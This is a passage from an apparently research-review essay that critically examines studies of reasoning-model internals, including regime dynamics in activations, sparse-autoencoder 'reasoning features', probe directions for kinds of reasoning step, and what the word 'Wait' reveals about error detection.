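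Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with their reasoning versions on four benchmarks. They report that the most consistent effect of reasoning training is a more differentiated structure of transitions. They measure this as the average distance between each row of T and a row in which every regime is equally likely. But if a regime continues with probability p and otherwise switches to each of the others with equal probability, that distance is just p − 1/K. The last column of the table applies this formula to the paper's averages, using the effective number of regimes for K.

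| Model (base → reasoning) | Effective number of regimes | Chance of staying | Reported transition score | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

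The two columns are almost identical, so the score adds little information beyond the number of regimes and the chance of staying in one. It gives no evidence that reasoning models move between regimes in a particular order. The chance of staying, which gives the paper its title, hardly changed in two of the four pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama base model on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its chance of staying fell. The number of regimes rose clearly only in the two smaller Qwen models. This may partly reflect the length of the traces, since the criterion used to choose the number of regimes tends to favor more of them when there is more data.

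Better evidence for persistence comes from a test that used five regimes for every model and only the GSM8K problems that both versions solved. The average run of sentences in one regime was longer in the reasoning versions, at 8.65 compared with 2.86 for Qwen 14B and 4.73 compared with 2.18 for Qwen 1.5B. The encoder doesn't seem to create this difference by pulling neighbouring sentences together. In a separate control, the researchers trained it on pairs of non-adjacent sentences, and the reasoning models were still more likely to stay in the same regime.

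### Could the regimes be sections of the text?

A written solution may set out the problem, calculate for several sentences, check the result and state the answer, and each phase has its own vocabulary. If a reasoning model writes ten sentences of checking where its base model writes three, its activations would stay longer in a "checking" regime even if that regime represented only the language of checking.

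In the paper's own analysis, another language model read the sentences and assigned each to a stage, such as computation, uncertainty or self-checking. In Qwen 1.5B, 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work fell into the same regime. Harrasse and colleagues present this as functional specialisation. Since the labels came from the text, it also means that a reader could often guess the regime from the words.

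Their two main controls don't distinguish between these readings. In the first, they shuffled the stored activations of each trace before fitting the system. For the reasoning version of Qwen 14B on GSM8K, the average run fell from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. Without shuffling, the system predicted the next vector slightly better than a single linear rule did, but with shuffling it did much worse than the rule. This shows that the order of the sentences matters, but shuffling would have the same effect whether the system had found phases of reasoning or sections of text.

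The second control, the state swap, kept the fitted rules but assigned them to the wrong regimes. This made predictions worse, and the paper calls the swap a causal intervention. But the swap changed only the fitted system, not the language model. It confirms that the rules differ from one another, which the fitting procedure was designed to find.

Using several regimes instead of one linear rule also improves prediction only modestly. On GSM8K and MATH-500, it raised R², the share of variation that the system predicts, by 0.035 to 0.116. The gain was larger for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six comparisons, which fits poorly with the claim that reasoning training creates a richer set of regimes.

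A direct test would be to have both models read the same traces. If the base model's activations showed the same long runs when it read the reasoning model's text, the difference would lie in what the models write. If not, the case for a change in internal dynamics would be much stronger. A second test would be to fit the system to a simple numerical summary of each sentence's words and check whether the same regimes appear.

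The regimes can be useful whichever explanation is right. The researchers generated four partial solutions to each problem, dropped three using a score based partly on regimes associated with failure, and continued with the fourth and some fresh attempts. This method beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 points across all 12. Text that suggests a solution is going wrong could support the same kind of selection.

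### Pushing the path

Two of the four studies also steered the model while it wrote. Sun and colleagues averaged the activations from correct solutions at each step to define an ideal path. When a new solution strayed too far from this path, they pushed its activations back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but barely changed on shorter ones. The percentages are consistent with groups of 171 and 65 problems, so the gains would be 13 and 5 problems.

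An average over thousands of different problems can't contain the specific number that the next step needs. If the gains are real, the push must have helped in a more general way, perhaps by keeping the model to its usual format or by stopping it from finishing too soon. Another of the study's experiments fits the second possibility. The researchers found the direction from activations before ordinary steps to activations before the answer marker. Adding this direction shortened solutions and subtracting it lengthened them, and at moderate strengths accuracy changed by only about one percentage point. At high strengths, the model repeated itself in loops. This is good evidence that the model uses a state connected with stopping, but a model can stop at a suitable point without representing the logic of the problem.

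Harrasse and colleagues tried to transplant the dynamics of a reasoning model into its base model. Every 20 tokens, they found the regime nearest to the base model's current activation, looked up the most likely next regime in the reasoning model's transition matrix, and nudged the activation accordingly. Because regimes usually continue with a probability of around 0.8, the most likely next regime is generally the current one. The nudges would therefore mostly have pushed the base model to stay in its current regime rather than follow a new sequence of regimes.

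Harrasse and colleagues tested this on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges and eight new attempts, Qwen 1.5B solved 60% of these problems from GSM8K and 24% from MATH-500, and Llama 8B solved 46% and 33%. The paper compares these results with a baseline of zero, but the baseline is zero only because the researchers selected problems the model had failed. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and will succeed at least once in eight more attempts without nudges with probability 57%. They report neither a second set of ordinary attempts nor random nudges of the same size, so the improvement could come from the fresh attempts, from nudging the model in any direction or from the transplanted dynamics.

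## Do "reasoning features" detect reasoning or its vocabulary?

A trajectory reflects everything the model represents at each step, so it is hard to tell which part relates to reasoning. Sparse autoencoders give a finer view by splitting each activation into features that might each represent one concept. Several teams have reported features for reflection, uncertainty or other aspects of reasoning.

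Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested more than a thousand candidate reasoning features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and found none that followed reasoning rather than its usual wording. However, in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that activations differ between eight kinds of reasoning step, and they argue that wording doesn't explain the differences.

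### Finding features by contrast

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually look for those that are more active on reasoning text than on other text. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from individual words. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with ordinary written solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more common in the traces and seemed to signal uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then scored the 65,536 features of an SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

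score = (share of activation near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share of activation elsewhere).

"Near" means from two tokens before a word to three tokens after it. H runs from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the words, to 1, for a feature that responds to all ten equally. A detector for "wait" alone would therefore score below zero, while one for the whole group would score well. The researchers took the 200 highest-scoring features, read passages that activated them, and kept 46.

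Other teams contrasted whole texts. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave small Pythia models each problem with and without three worked examples, and ranked features by the difference in activation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to remove punctuation and connectives from the contrast. They had GPT-4.1 write one solution to each problem in words and another in symbols, then selected the features whose average activation differed most between the two. This cancels out a feature for commas, which is about equally active on both versions, but it would also cancel out a feature for the inference that both versions share. The contrast that remains is between words and symbols, and two of the features they highlight respond to statements about variables and to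 numeric expressions.

Galichin and colleagues have some evidence that their 46 reasoning features involve more than vocabulary. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model's activations on ordinary text, then continued its training with different combinations of model and text. They counted a reasoning feature as present if the new SAE had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). When they used the base model with reasoning traces, 4% of the 46 features were present. In the two runs that ended with the reasoning model and reasoning traces, 60% and 51% were present.

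Both models read the same kind of text, so the features seem to depend on reasoning training. But that training also teaches a model to write "Wait" and "Alternatively", which alone could produce a direction that makes such words likely to come next. The original SAE was also trained on the reasoning model, with reasoning traces in its data, so runs that combined the two were always likely to match it best.

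### Three requirements

Ma and colleagues set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text. It must stay inactive on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must stay active when someone rewords the reasoning but keeps its logic. Selecting features by how much more active they are on reasoning text checks only the first requirement.

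Their main experiments covered two Gemma 3 models at three layers each, and the distilled Llama model that Galichin and colleagues studied, with that team's SAE. They compared 1,000 passages of web text with 1,000 from each of two sets of reasoning traces, one on mathematics and one on general questions. Each passage was 64 tokens long. For each feature, they took the highest activation in every passage and computed Cohen's d, which is the average on reasoning passages minus the average on web passages, divided by the standard deviation. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning passages and 4 on web passages, with a standard deviation of 2, then d is 1. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates in each setting, and their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across settings.

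### Why sparsity favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that such features will follow wording. Suppose that the activation on reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue that every trace contains, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything that varies from trace to trace, spread at random over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its overall size. The SAE describes h by choosing one coefficient zᵢ per direction so as to minimise

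‖h − Wz‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₖ|),

where the columns of W are the k directions. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, and the second penalises the use of many or large coefficients. The best solution moves every coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2 and sets any smaller coordinate to exactly zero.

Let a and b both be 1 and let λ be 0.4, so that every coordinate loses 0.2. The cue keeps 0.8 of its strength, or 64% of its energy (its squared length). If the varied part is spread over 100 directions, its typical size in each is 1/√100 = 0.1, and most of its coordinates disappear. The theorem states that the share of its energy that survives is on average at most

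√(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

| Number of varied directions | Typical size in each | u | Upper limit on energy kept | Energy actually kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

The cue and the varied part start with equal energy in every row, but only the cue remains once the variation has enough directions. For SAEs that instead keep only the K largest coordinates, the paper proves that the share of the varied part's energy that is kept is at most K(2 log(2(k − 1)) + 2)/(k − 1), which is 17% for 10 coordinates and 1,000 varied directions.

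The proof does not require v₁ to stand for a word. If the model marked every deduction with the same internal signal, an SAE would capture that signal too. The theorem explains why an SAE would capture what is constant in reasoning text and lose what varies, but experiments have to determine whether the constant part is wording. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as a motivation for their experiments.

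### Inserting a few words

To test the second requirement, they found the tokens that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted them into web text. They usually put three tokens in a 64-token passage, either at the start, scattered through the text or in place of other words. They also tried inserting pairs and triplets of tokens that often occur together. They counted a feature as responding if the most effective insertion method raised its activation by a d of at least 0.2, and as responding strongly if d reached 0.8.

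| Model | Settings tested | Candidates that responded (%) | Candidates that responded strongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 45–83 | 23–54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6 | 72–90 | 39–66 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 2 | 59–77 | 25–46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 67–83 | 26–37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 43–46 | 6–8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 43–56 | 1–2 |

The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% covers the first three rows and includes weak responses, where activation rose by as little as a fifth of a standard deviation. In the Gemma 2 models, hardly any candidate features responded strongly. The results are still substantial evidence against contrastive selection, because in most settings at least a quarter of the supposed reasoning features reacted strongly to a few words in text that contained no reasoning.

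A feature that responds to inserted words may also detect something else. In the Gemma 3 setting with the fewest responding features, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for the close match in the averages, while typical features still responded more to reasoning text.

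### Searching for counterexamples

Candid  features that did not respond to insertions could still be detecting longer patterns of phrasing. Ma and colleagues examined up to 20 of them in each setting, 248 across the main experiments. They showed Gemini 3 Pro the passages that activated a feature and asked what pattern the feature might detect. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning text that contained the pattern, and reworded the original reasoning to avoid it. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature above 50% of the feature's highest activation on the reasoning passages, and a reworded passage counted if it activated the feature below 5% of that level. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early after three successes of each kind.

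None of the 248 features passed. One, from Gemma 3 4B, was active on a passage about a girl who has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, in which the writer says they need to subtract. The feature was inactive when Gemini rewrote the subtraction impersonally, but active on a text in which someone "first comprehensively filtered the water supply" and then inspected the tanks. It seems to detect first-person accounts of doing things in order, with adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly".

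Other counterexamples are less convincing. One feature fired on advice that tourists who want to reach a ruined temple must cross the jungle and then a river. The paper counts this as text without reasoning, but working out which steps lead to a goal is a kind of planning. Some of the rewording also changed more than style. In one original passage, the writer decides to consider the current state of AI research and then thinks about which areas are most active. The reworded version contains only the claim that generative AI is advancing quickly, without the process of choosing what to consider.

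The search also lacked a positive control. With up to 50 attempts in each direction, a capable model might find counterexamples for almost any feature, even a well-accepted detector of French text, for example. Running a few such features through the procedure would show how informative the score of zero out of 248 is. Gemini also made the final classification after weighing all the evidence, and a few searches reached the ten-round limit.

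In a small additional test, Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with each of its top three features, using a single steering strength. Accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 was 26.7% without steering and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 37.9% without steering and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in their abstract, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering probably disrupted the model's responses in general. Galichin and colleagues reported higher accuracy after steering with some of their features, but Ma and colleagues point out that neither outcome is enough to determine what a feature represents. Strengthening a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, which might change its answers even if the feature represented only the word.

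Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. A feature might respond to both a phrase and some aspect of reasoning, or the model might represent reasoning across many features. They also selected candidates by Cohen's d rather than by Galichin and colleagues' score, so they did not specifically test that team's 46 features. The models in these experiments only read short fragments of existing text, so a feature that tracks a model's own progress on a problem would probably have been inactive.

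### Eight kinds of step

Jeong and colleagues had models write their own reasoning traces and asked whether the activations differ between kinds of step. They took the kinds from *How to Solve It*, a 1945 book by the mathematician George Pólya, which divides problem-solving into understanding the problem, planning, carrying out the plan and looking back. Their full scheme has 28 operations, and they analysed eight common ones.

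| Operation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Repeating from the question that two numbers add up to 10 |
| Direct mapping | Writing that statement as x + y = 10 |
| Decomposition | Dividing a heptagon into triangles to find its area |
| Recall | Retrieving the formula for the area of a circle |
| Deduction | Concluding that x ≥ 4 because x is a whole number greater than 3 |
| Algebraic manipulation | Turning x + y = 10 into y = 10 − x |
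| Arithmetic computation | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Final answer | Stating that x = 3 and y = 7 |

The eight do not include detecting errors or checking the strategy, which were less common, so the study provides little evidence about the steps that "Wait" usually introduces.

Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 31B wrote traces for mathematics problems and for questions that require theorems. GPT-5 divided the traces with correct answers into spans and labeled each span. To check the labels, seven people judged 84 spans, with three people judging each. At least two of the three agreed on 81 spans, and GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of the 84, or 76%. The labels are good enough to show an overall pattern, but many individual ones may be wrong.

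For each span, the researchers compressed the activations into a vector z of seven numbers, using a method that separates the labelled groups as far as possible. They then computed a direction for each operation c,

d = (μ_c − μ_other) / ‖μ_c − μ_other‖,

where μ_c is the average of z over training spans with that label and μ_other is the average over all the rest. A new span's score for the operation is z · d. Suppose there were two dimensions instead of seven, with averages of (3, 1) for deductions and (0, −3) for other spans. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so d is (0.6, 0.8). A new span at (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 for deduction, and one at (−1, 0.5) scores −0.2.

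### Words, position and context

Jeong and colleagues compared these scores with those of two baseline classifiers. One used only the span's location in the trace, and the other used only the span's words, either as plain counts or with more weight on distinctive words. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each operation from the other seven, averaged over all eight operations.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Activations |
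|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The activations did better than either baseline in all three models. This was still true when they were compressed without using the labels, with scores of 0.938, 0.914 and 0.872. Words were most useful for detecting decomposition, which has stock phrases. On a stricter measure of precision, the word classifier detected decomposition slightly better than the activations did.

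More specific controls also counted against a simple vocabulary explanation. On spans containing words typical of a different operation, the directions for Qwen3-8B still averaged an AUROC of 0.919. Another test compared a span's score with the scores of two others, one with similar words but a different label and one with the same label but different words. The label mattered more than the words for all eight operations, but the evidence was unclear for recall, algebraic manipulation and arithmetic. Among spans full of digits and symbols, arithmetic was still distinguishable from other operations, though the AUROC was 0.816 and there were only ten arithmetic spans.

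Even the same token had different activations in different operations. Words such as "the", "of" and "so" occur in both recall and final answers. Their scores for the two operations overlapped in the early layers of Qwen3-8B but separated in the middle layers. The word alone can't explain this separation, but the earlier words might, because attention has added information from them by the middle layers. The "the" in "the formula for the area" would differ from the "the" in "so the answer is" in any model that combines a word with its context.

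The researchers then blocked this flow of information by preventing the first token of a span from attending to the 30 tokens before it, while keeping the text fixed. Scores for the correct operation fell by 0.44 on average, with clear drops for five of the eight operations. This is causal evidence that the model draws on earlier text when it represents the start of a new step, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to decide what to write.

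To test whether any context-dependent label would behave this way, they repeated the procedure on a Harry Potter novel, with labels such as question, response and speculation. Blocking attention did not lower those scores. But the probe for the novel averaged an AUROC of only 0.551 across layers, compared with 0.936 for reasoning operations. Chance is 0.5, so the novel probe's score had little room to fall, and the contrast is weak evidence that reasoning steps are special.

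Jeong and colleagues also applied the directions to traces with wrong answers, comparing spans that contained a factual error with spans from the same traces that did not. For the five operations with enough examples, the average AUROC was 0.955 for spans with errors and 0.971 for spans without, and the drop was clearest for deduction and arithmetic. The directions therefore identify the kind of step and not whether it is right. A model that writes "10 − 3 = 6" is still doing arithmetic, or at least writing something that looks like arithmetic.

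### What a better reader could find in the text

Jeong and colleagues used more controls for wording than most studies of this kind, but GPT-5 chose the labels by reading the traces. A classifier that could read as well as GPT-5 would therefore reproduce the labels from the text alone. If the activations beat the word classifier, it must be because the word classifier doesn't use everything in the text, not because the activations contain information that the text lacks.

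That classifier ignored word order and everything outside the span. A span that consists only of "x + y = 10" is direct mapping if the question says in words that two numbers add up to 10, extraction if the question already contains the equation, and algebraic manipulation if the previous line was "y = 10 − x". The word counts are the same in all three cases, but the model's activations differ because they also depend on the question and the previous line. The difference between 0.849 and 0.937 may simply measure how much context helps. The position and word baselines were also separate, and a classifier that used both would probably have done better than either.

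A fairer baseline would be a small language model, like the DeBERTa that matched Kirin's probe, fine-tuned to predict the labels from the question and the trace up to the end of the span. Another would use the activations of a different model that reads the same traces. If these baselines separated the operations equally well, the pattern would be a property of the text that any competent language model would represent.

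Testing the directions on operations the model performs without writing them down would help separate reasoning from its vocabulary. For example, a model could answer a subtraction problem immediately, with no written reasoning, and then answer a similarly worded question that has the same kind of answer but only requires recall. If the direction for arithmetic, learned from written sums, became active just before the first answer but not the second, it would respond to more than the look of a written calculation. Jeong and colleagues did not run this test or steer the model with the directions, so the model may represent the kind of step it is writing without using that representation.

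### How both can be right

The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Ma and colleagues looked for a single SAE feature that separates reasoning from other text. Jeong and colleagues used labels to find directions that separate one kind of reasoning step from another, and such a direction can combine many features that don't individually identify the step. Chen and colleagues also found signs that the relevant information is spread across many features. When they copied features from a run with worked examples into a run without examples, the information that made the right answer more likely was not confined to the features that differed most between the runs.

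Averages can also reveal a signal that an SAE discards. In the numerical example above, the SAE sets every coordinate smaller than 0.2 to zero. Suppose that deductions share a component of 0.1 in some direction, and that other variation in that direction also has a typical size of 0.1. The SAE would set this coordinate to zero for most deductions. But averaging 300 labelled deductions, the number Jeong and colleagues used for training, would measure the shared component with a standard error of 0.1/√300, or about 0.006, which is small enough to make the direction easy to find.

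Phrases like "First, I need to" distinguish reasoning traces from web pages, so they dominate a comparison of the two. They are less useful for distinguishing a deduction from an algebraic step in the same trace, so that comparison can depend more on other information.

Ma and colleagues also tested their SAE features more severely than Jeong and colleagues tested their directions. Jeong and colleagues checked the directions on spans as the models had written them, including some with misleading vocabulary, but nobody rewrote those spans to defeat the directions. One of the features that Ma and colleagues rejected was active on instructions for packing china, in which the writer wraps the plates separately and the cups individually. The direction for decomposition might respond to the same instructions, and might miss a decomposition that avoids the stock phrases. Running the counterexample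 search on the eight directions would test whether they fail as the SAE features did.

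## What does the word "Wait" show about the model's state?

"Wait" became the best-known word in reasoning traces after DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and found that it wrote "wait" and similar words several times more often as training went on. Reports followed of an "aha moment" in which the model had supposedly learned to re-evaluate its own steps. That interpretation makes one claim about where the word comes from and another about what it does, and either could be true without the other. For example, a model might copy "Wait" from its training data and still write it mainly when it has detected a mistake.

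### Where the word comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word in solutions to MATH-500 problems from 120 models. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 trained models still wrote the word less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. (Its base model scored so low partly because of the prompt template.)

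| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The exception in the first row is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its base model wrote the word once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to begin a correction. The base model may have seen reasoning traces during pretraining, but its developers' report leaves this unclear.

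OLMo-3's developers released versions from every stage of training, so we can see when "Wait" became common. The word appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 0.1% to 35.7% in the same stage, so the increase in "Wait" coincided with other large changes in the model.

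The effect of reinforcement learning on the rate depended on the recipe. OLMo-3's published recipe raised it from about 5 to about 13. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base for 400 steps with their own recipe, the rate fell to 81% of its starting value. They also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 traces with sentences that began "Wait,", which taught it to write the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model wrote the word zero times in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Many of its earlier responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so pressure to write less might have removed the word. But the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

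One reason "Wait" might spread beyond places where it is useful is that this kind of training gives every token in a successful trace the same credit, including a "Wait" that followed a correct step. On one problem, the OLMo-3 base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", and the model at the end of training wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a correct value.

These counts measure only how often the word appears, and a model can recheck a step without writing "wait". Still, they show that more frequent use of "wait" does not prove that reinforcement learning has taught a model to reflect.

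### Does the word follow mistakes?

Kou and colleagues tested whether models write "Wait" less often after correct steps. They gave the models the beginning of a solution in two versions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded how often a revision marker, such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", appeared within the next two sentences.

The hit rate H is how often this happens after an error, and the false-alarm rate F is how often it happens without one. The researchers combined them into a sensitivity, d′, and a bias, c:

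d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If a model writes the marker equally often with and without an error, d′ is 0. A lower c means the model writes the marker more readily, whether or not there is an error.

The OLMo-3 base wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the beginnings with an error and 19.9% of those without. Since z(0.471) is −0.073 and z(0.199) is −0.845,

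d′ = −0.073 + 0.845 = 0.77

c = −½(−0.073 − 0.845) = 0.46.

After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, which gives a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0.01. The word had become a more sensitive sign of errors, but it was also more common when there were none. The table combines the results for all revision markers. The two "Think" models had already learned from reasoning traces before this stage.

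| Model | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B, trained from the base | 0.57 | 1.09 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | 0.82 | 1.02 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | 0.97 | 0.86 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Kou and colleagues predicted that the markers would lose their connection to errors as they became more common, just as frequent words in human languages often lose some of their meaning. In the first model, the connection grew stronger instead.

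A single "Wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose that one step in twenty is wrong. With the final rates for "wait", the chance that a step followed by the word is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.737) / (0.05 × 0.737 + 0.95 × 0.254) = 0.13.

With the base model's rates it would be 0.11. Most of the time, then, the word would follow a correct step in either model.

The test does provide evidence against the simplest template account. A model that only reproduced a familiar pattern would write "Wait, let me check" equally often after right and wrong sums. To respond differently, the network must process some information about whether the number fits. It need not have computed the correct sum, because a wrong number may simply be unlikely in that position. The marker could also come in the second sentence, after the model had redone the sum in writing. The researchers also inserted the errors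 themselves. A model's own errors may be harder for it to detect, because they are numbers to which it assigned enough probability to write them.

### Why "Wait" goes with wrong answers

In ordinary traces, "Wait" is more likely to appear when the final answer is wrong. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured the probability that a new paragraph would begin with "Wait" in the traces of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It averaged 15.4% in traces with correct answers and 25.8% in those with wrong ones. "Therefore" showed the opposite pattern, averaging 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in wrong ones.

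d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy and not just the word. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at different points in training. GPT-4o then judged whether each trace with a suitable cue word had really abandoned one approach for another. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 2.6% of mathematics traces contained such a shift. Those traces were right 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for the rest. Larger models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction.

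Hard questions explain part of this gap, because they lead to more errors and probably to more changes of strategy. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accounted for differences between problems, the gap for the small Qwen model shrank from 18.4 to 8.3 points.

The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, since a model may change strategy mainly in traces that are already going wrong. In a hypothetical set of 100 traces, 80 are sound and 20 contain an error. The model writes "Wait" in 20 of the sound traces and 15 of the flawed ones, and the word leads it to correct 5 of those 15. All the sound traces end in right answers, and the uncorrected flawed traces end in wrong ones.

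| Traces | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "Wait" | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Without "Wait" | 65 | 60 | 92% |

The word "Wait" raises overall accuracy from 80% to 85% here, yet traces that contain it are much less accurate than traces that don't. A fair test would stop a trace where the model is about to change its approach, then compare continuations with and without the change.

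Using GPT-4o as a judge also adds some uncertainty. Its judgments agreed well with people's on MATH-500, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But when Kou and colleagues audited 60 sentences, a different model's judgments showed revisions becoming rarer during OLMo-3's training (from 26.0% to 12.9%), while human experts' judgments showed them becoming more common (from 1.3% to 15.9%).

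Hwang and colleagues found signs that a model can learn to write "wait" without fully learning when to use it. They compared the distilled model, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. In each trace with a correct answer, they located the sharpest rise in the probability of that answer. Before this rise, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as the distilled model. However, each "wait" in the distilled model's traces was about four times as likely to come shortly before a large increase in that probability. The distilled model may place the word better, but large increases might also be more common after any word in its traces. The researchers describe their analysis as correlational.

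### Banning the word and adding it

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, prevented models from writing 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check" and "maybe". At each step, they lowered these words' scores so far that the model would almost never choose one. The table shows the results on AIME 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, normal (%) | Accuracy, words banned (%) | Change in length |
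|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 66.7 | 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 59.3 | 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.7 | 64.4 | −14% |

With only 30 questions, the differences in accuracy mean little, but a large part of the text was evidently unnecessary. The ban did not stop the models from checking their work. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected an invalid solution and tested its answer in both original equations. Without the ban, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment shows that these models can do without the words, but it doesn't rule out that the words reflect something about the model's state when they do appear, because a model that has detected an error can correct it without writing "Wait" first.

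Smaller Qwen3 models, trained on other models' traces, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 under the ban. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, since the 32-billion-parameter model had been trained with reinforcement learning. But the distilled models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so their size could also explain the drop. Hwang and colleagues banned "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If" in a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, and its average accuracy on three benchmarks fell modestly, from 81.0% to 77.3%.

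In *Aha-Flow Distillation*, Wang and Peng (2026) had another model replace phrases such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in training material with statements such as "I'm correcting myself", while keeping every calculation, dead end and correction. Using some of these rewritten traces as extra guidance in training raised the average scores of two Qwen3 models by 0.5 and 1.1 points. The gains are too small to favour the new wording, but the models did not need the original wording in all their training material.

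Inserting "Wait" into a model's reasoning tests whether the word can cause a revision. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral "Next," after correct steps and had a language model judge whether the continuation revised the step. The OLMo-3 base model was judged to revise the step in 11.7% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.0% after "Next,". After reinforcement learning, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,". In Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that never writes the word itself, the share of revisions was 36 percentage points higher after "Wait," than after "Next,". This would make sense if models respond to the ordinary meaning of "wait", which they can learn from any English text. However, the judge agreed poorly with human experts on this task (kappa 0.3), and an automatic measure of changed values proved unreliable, so the researchers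 call the result inconclusive.

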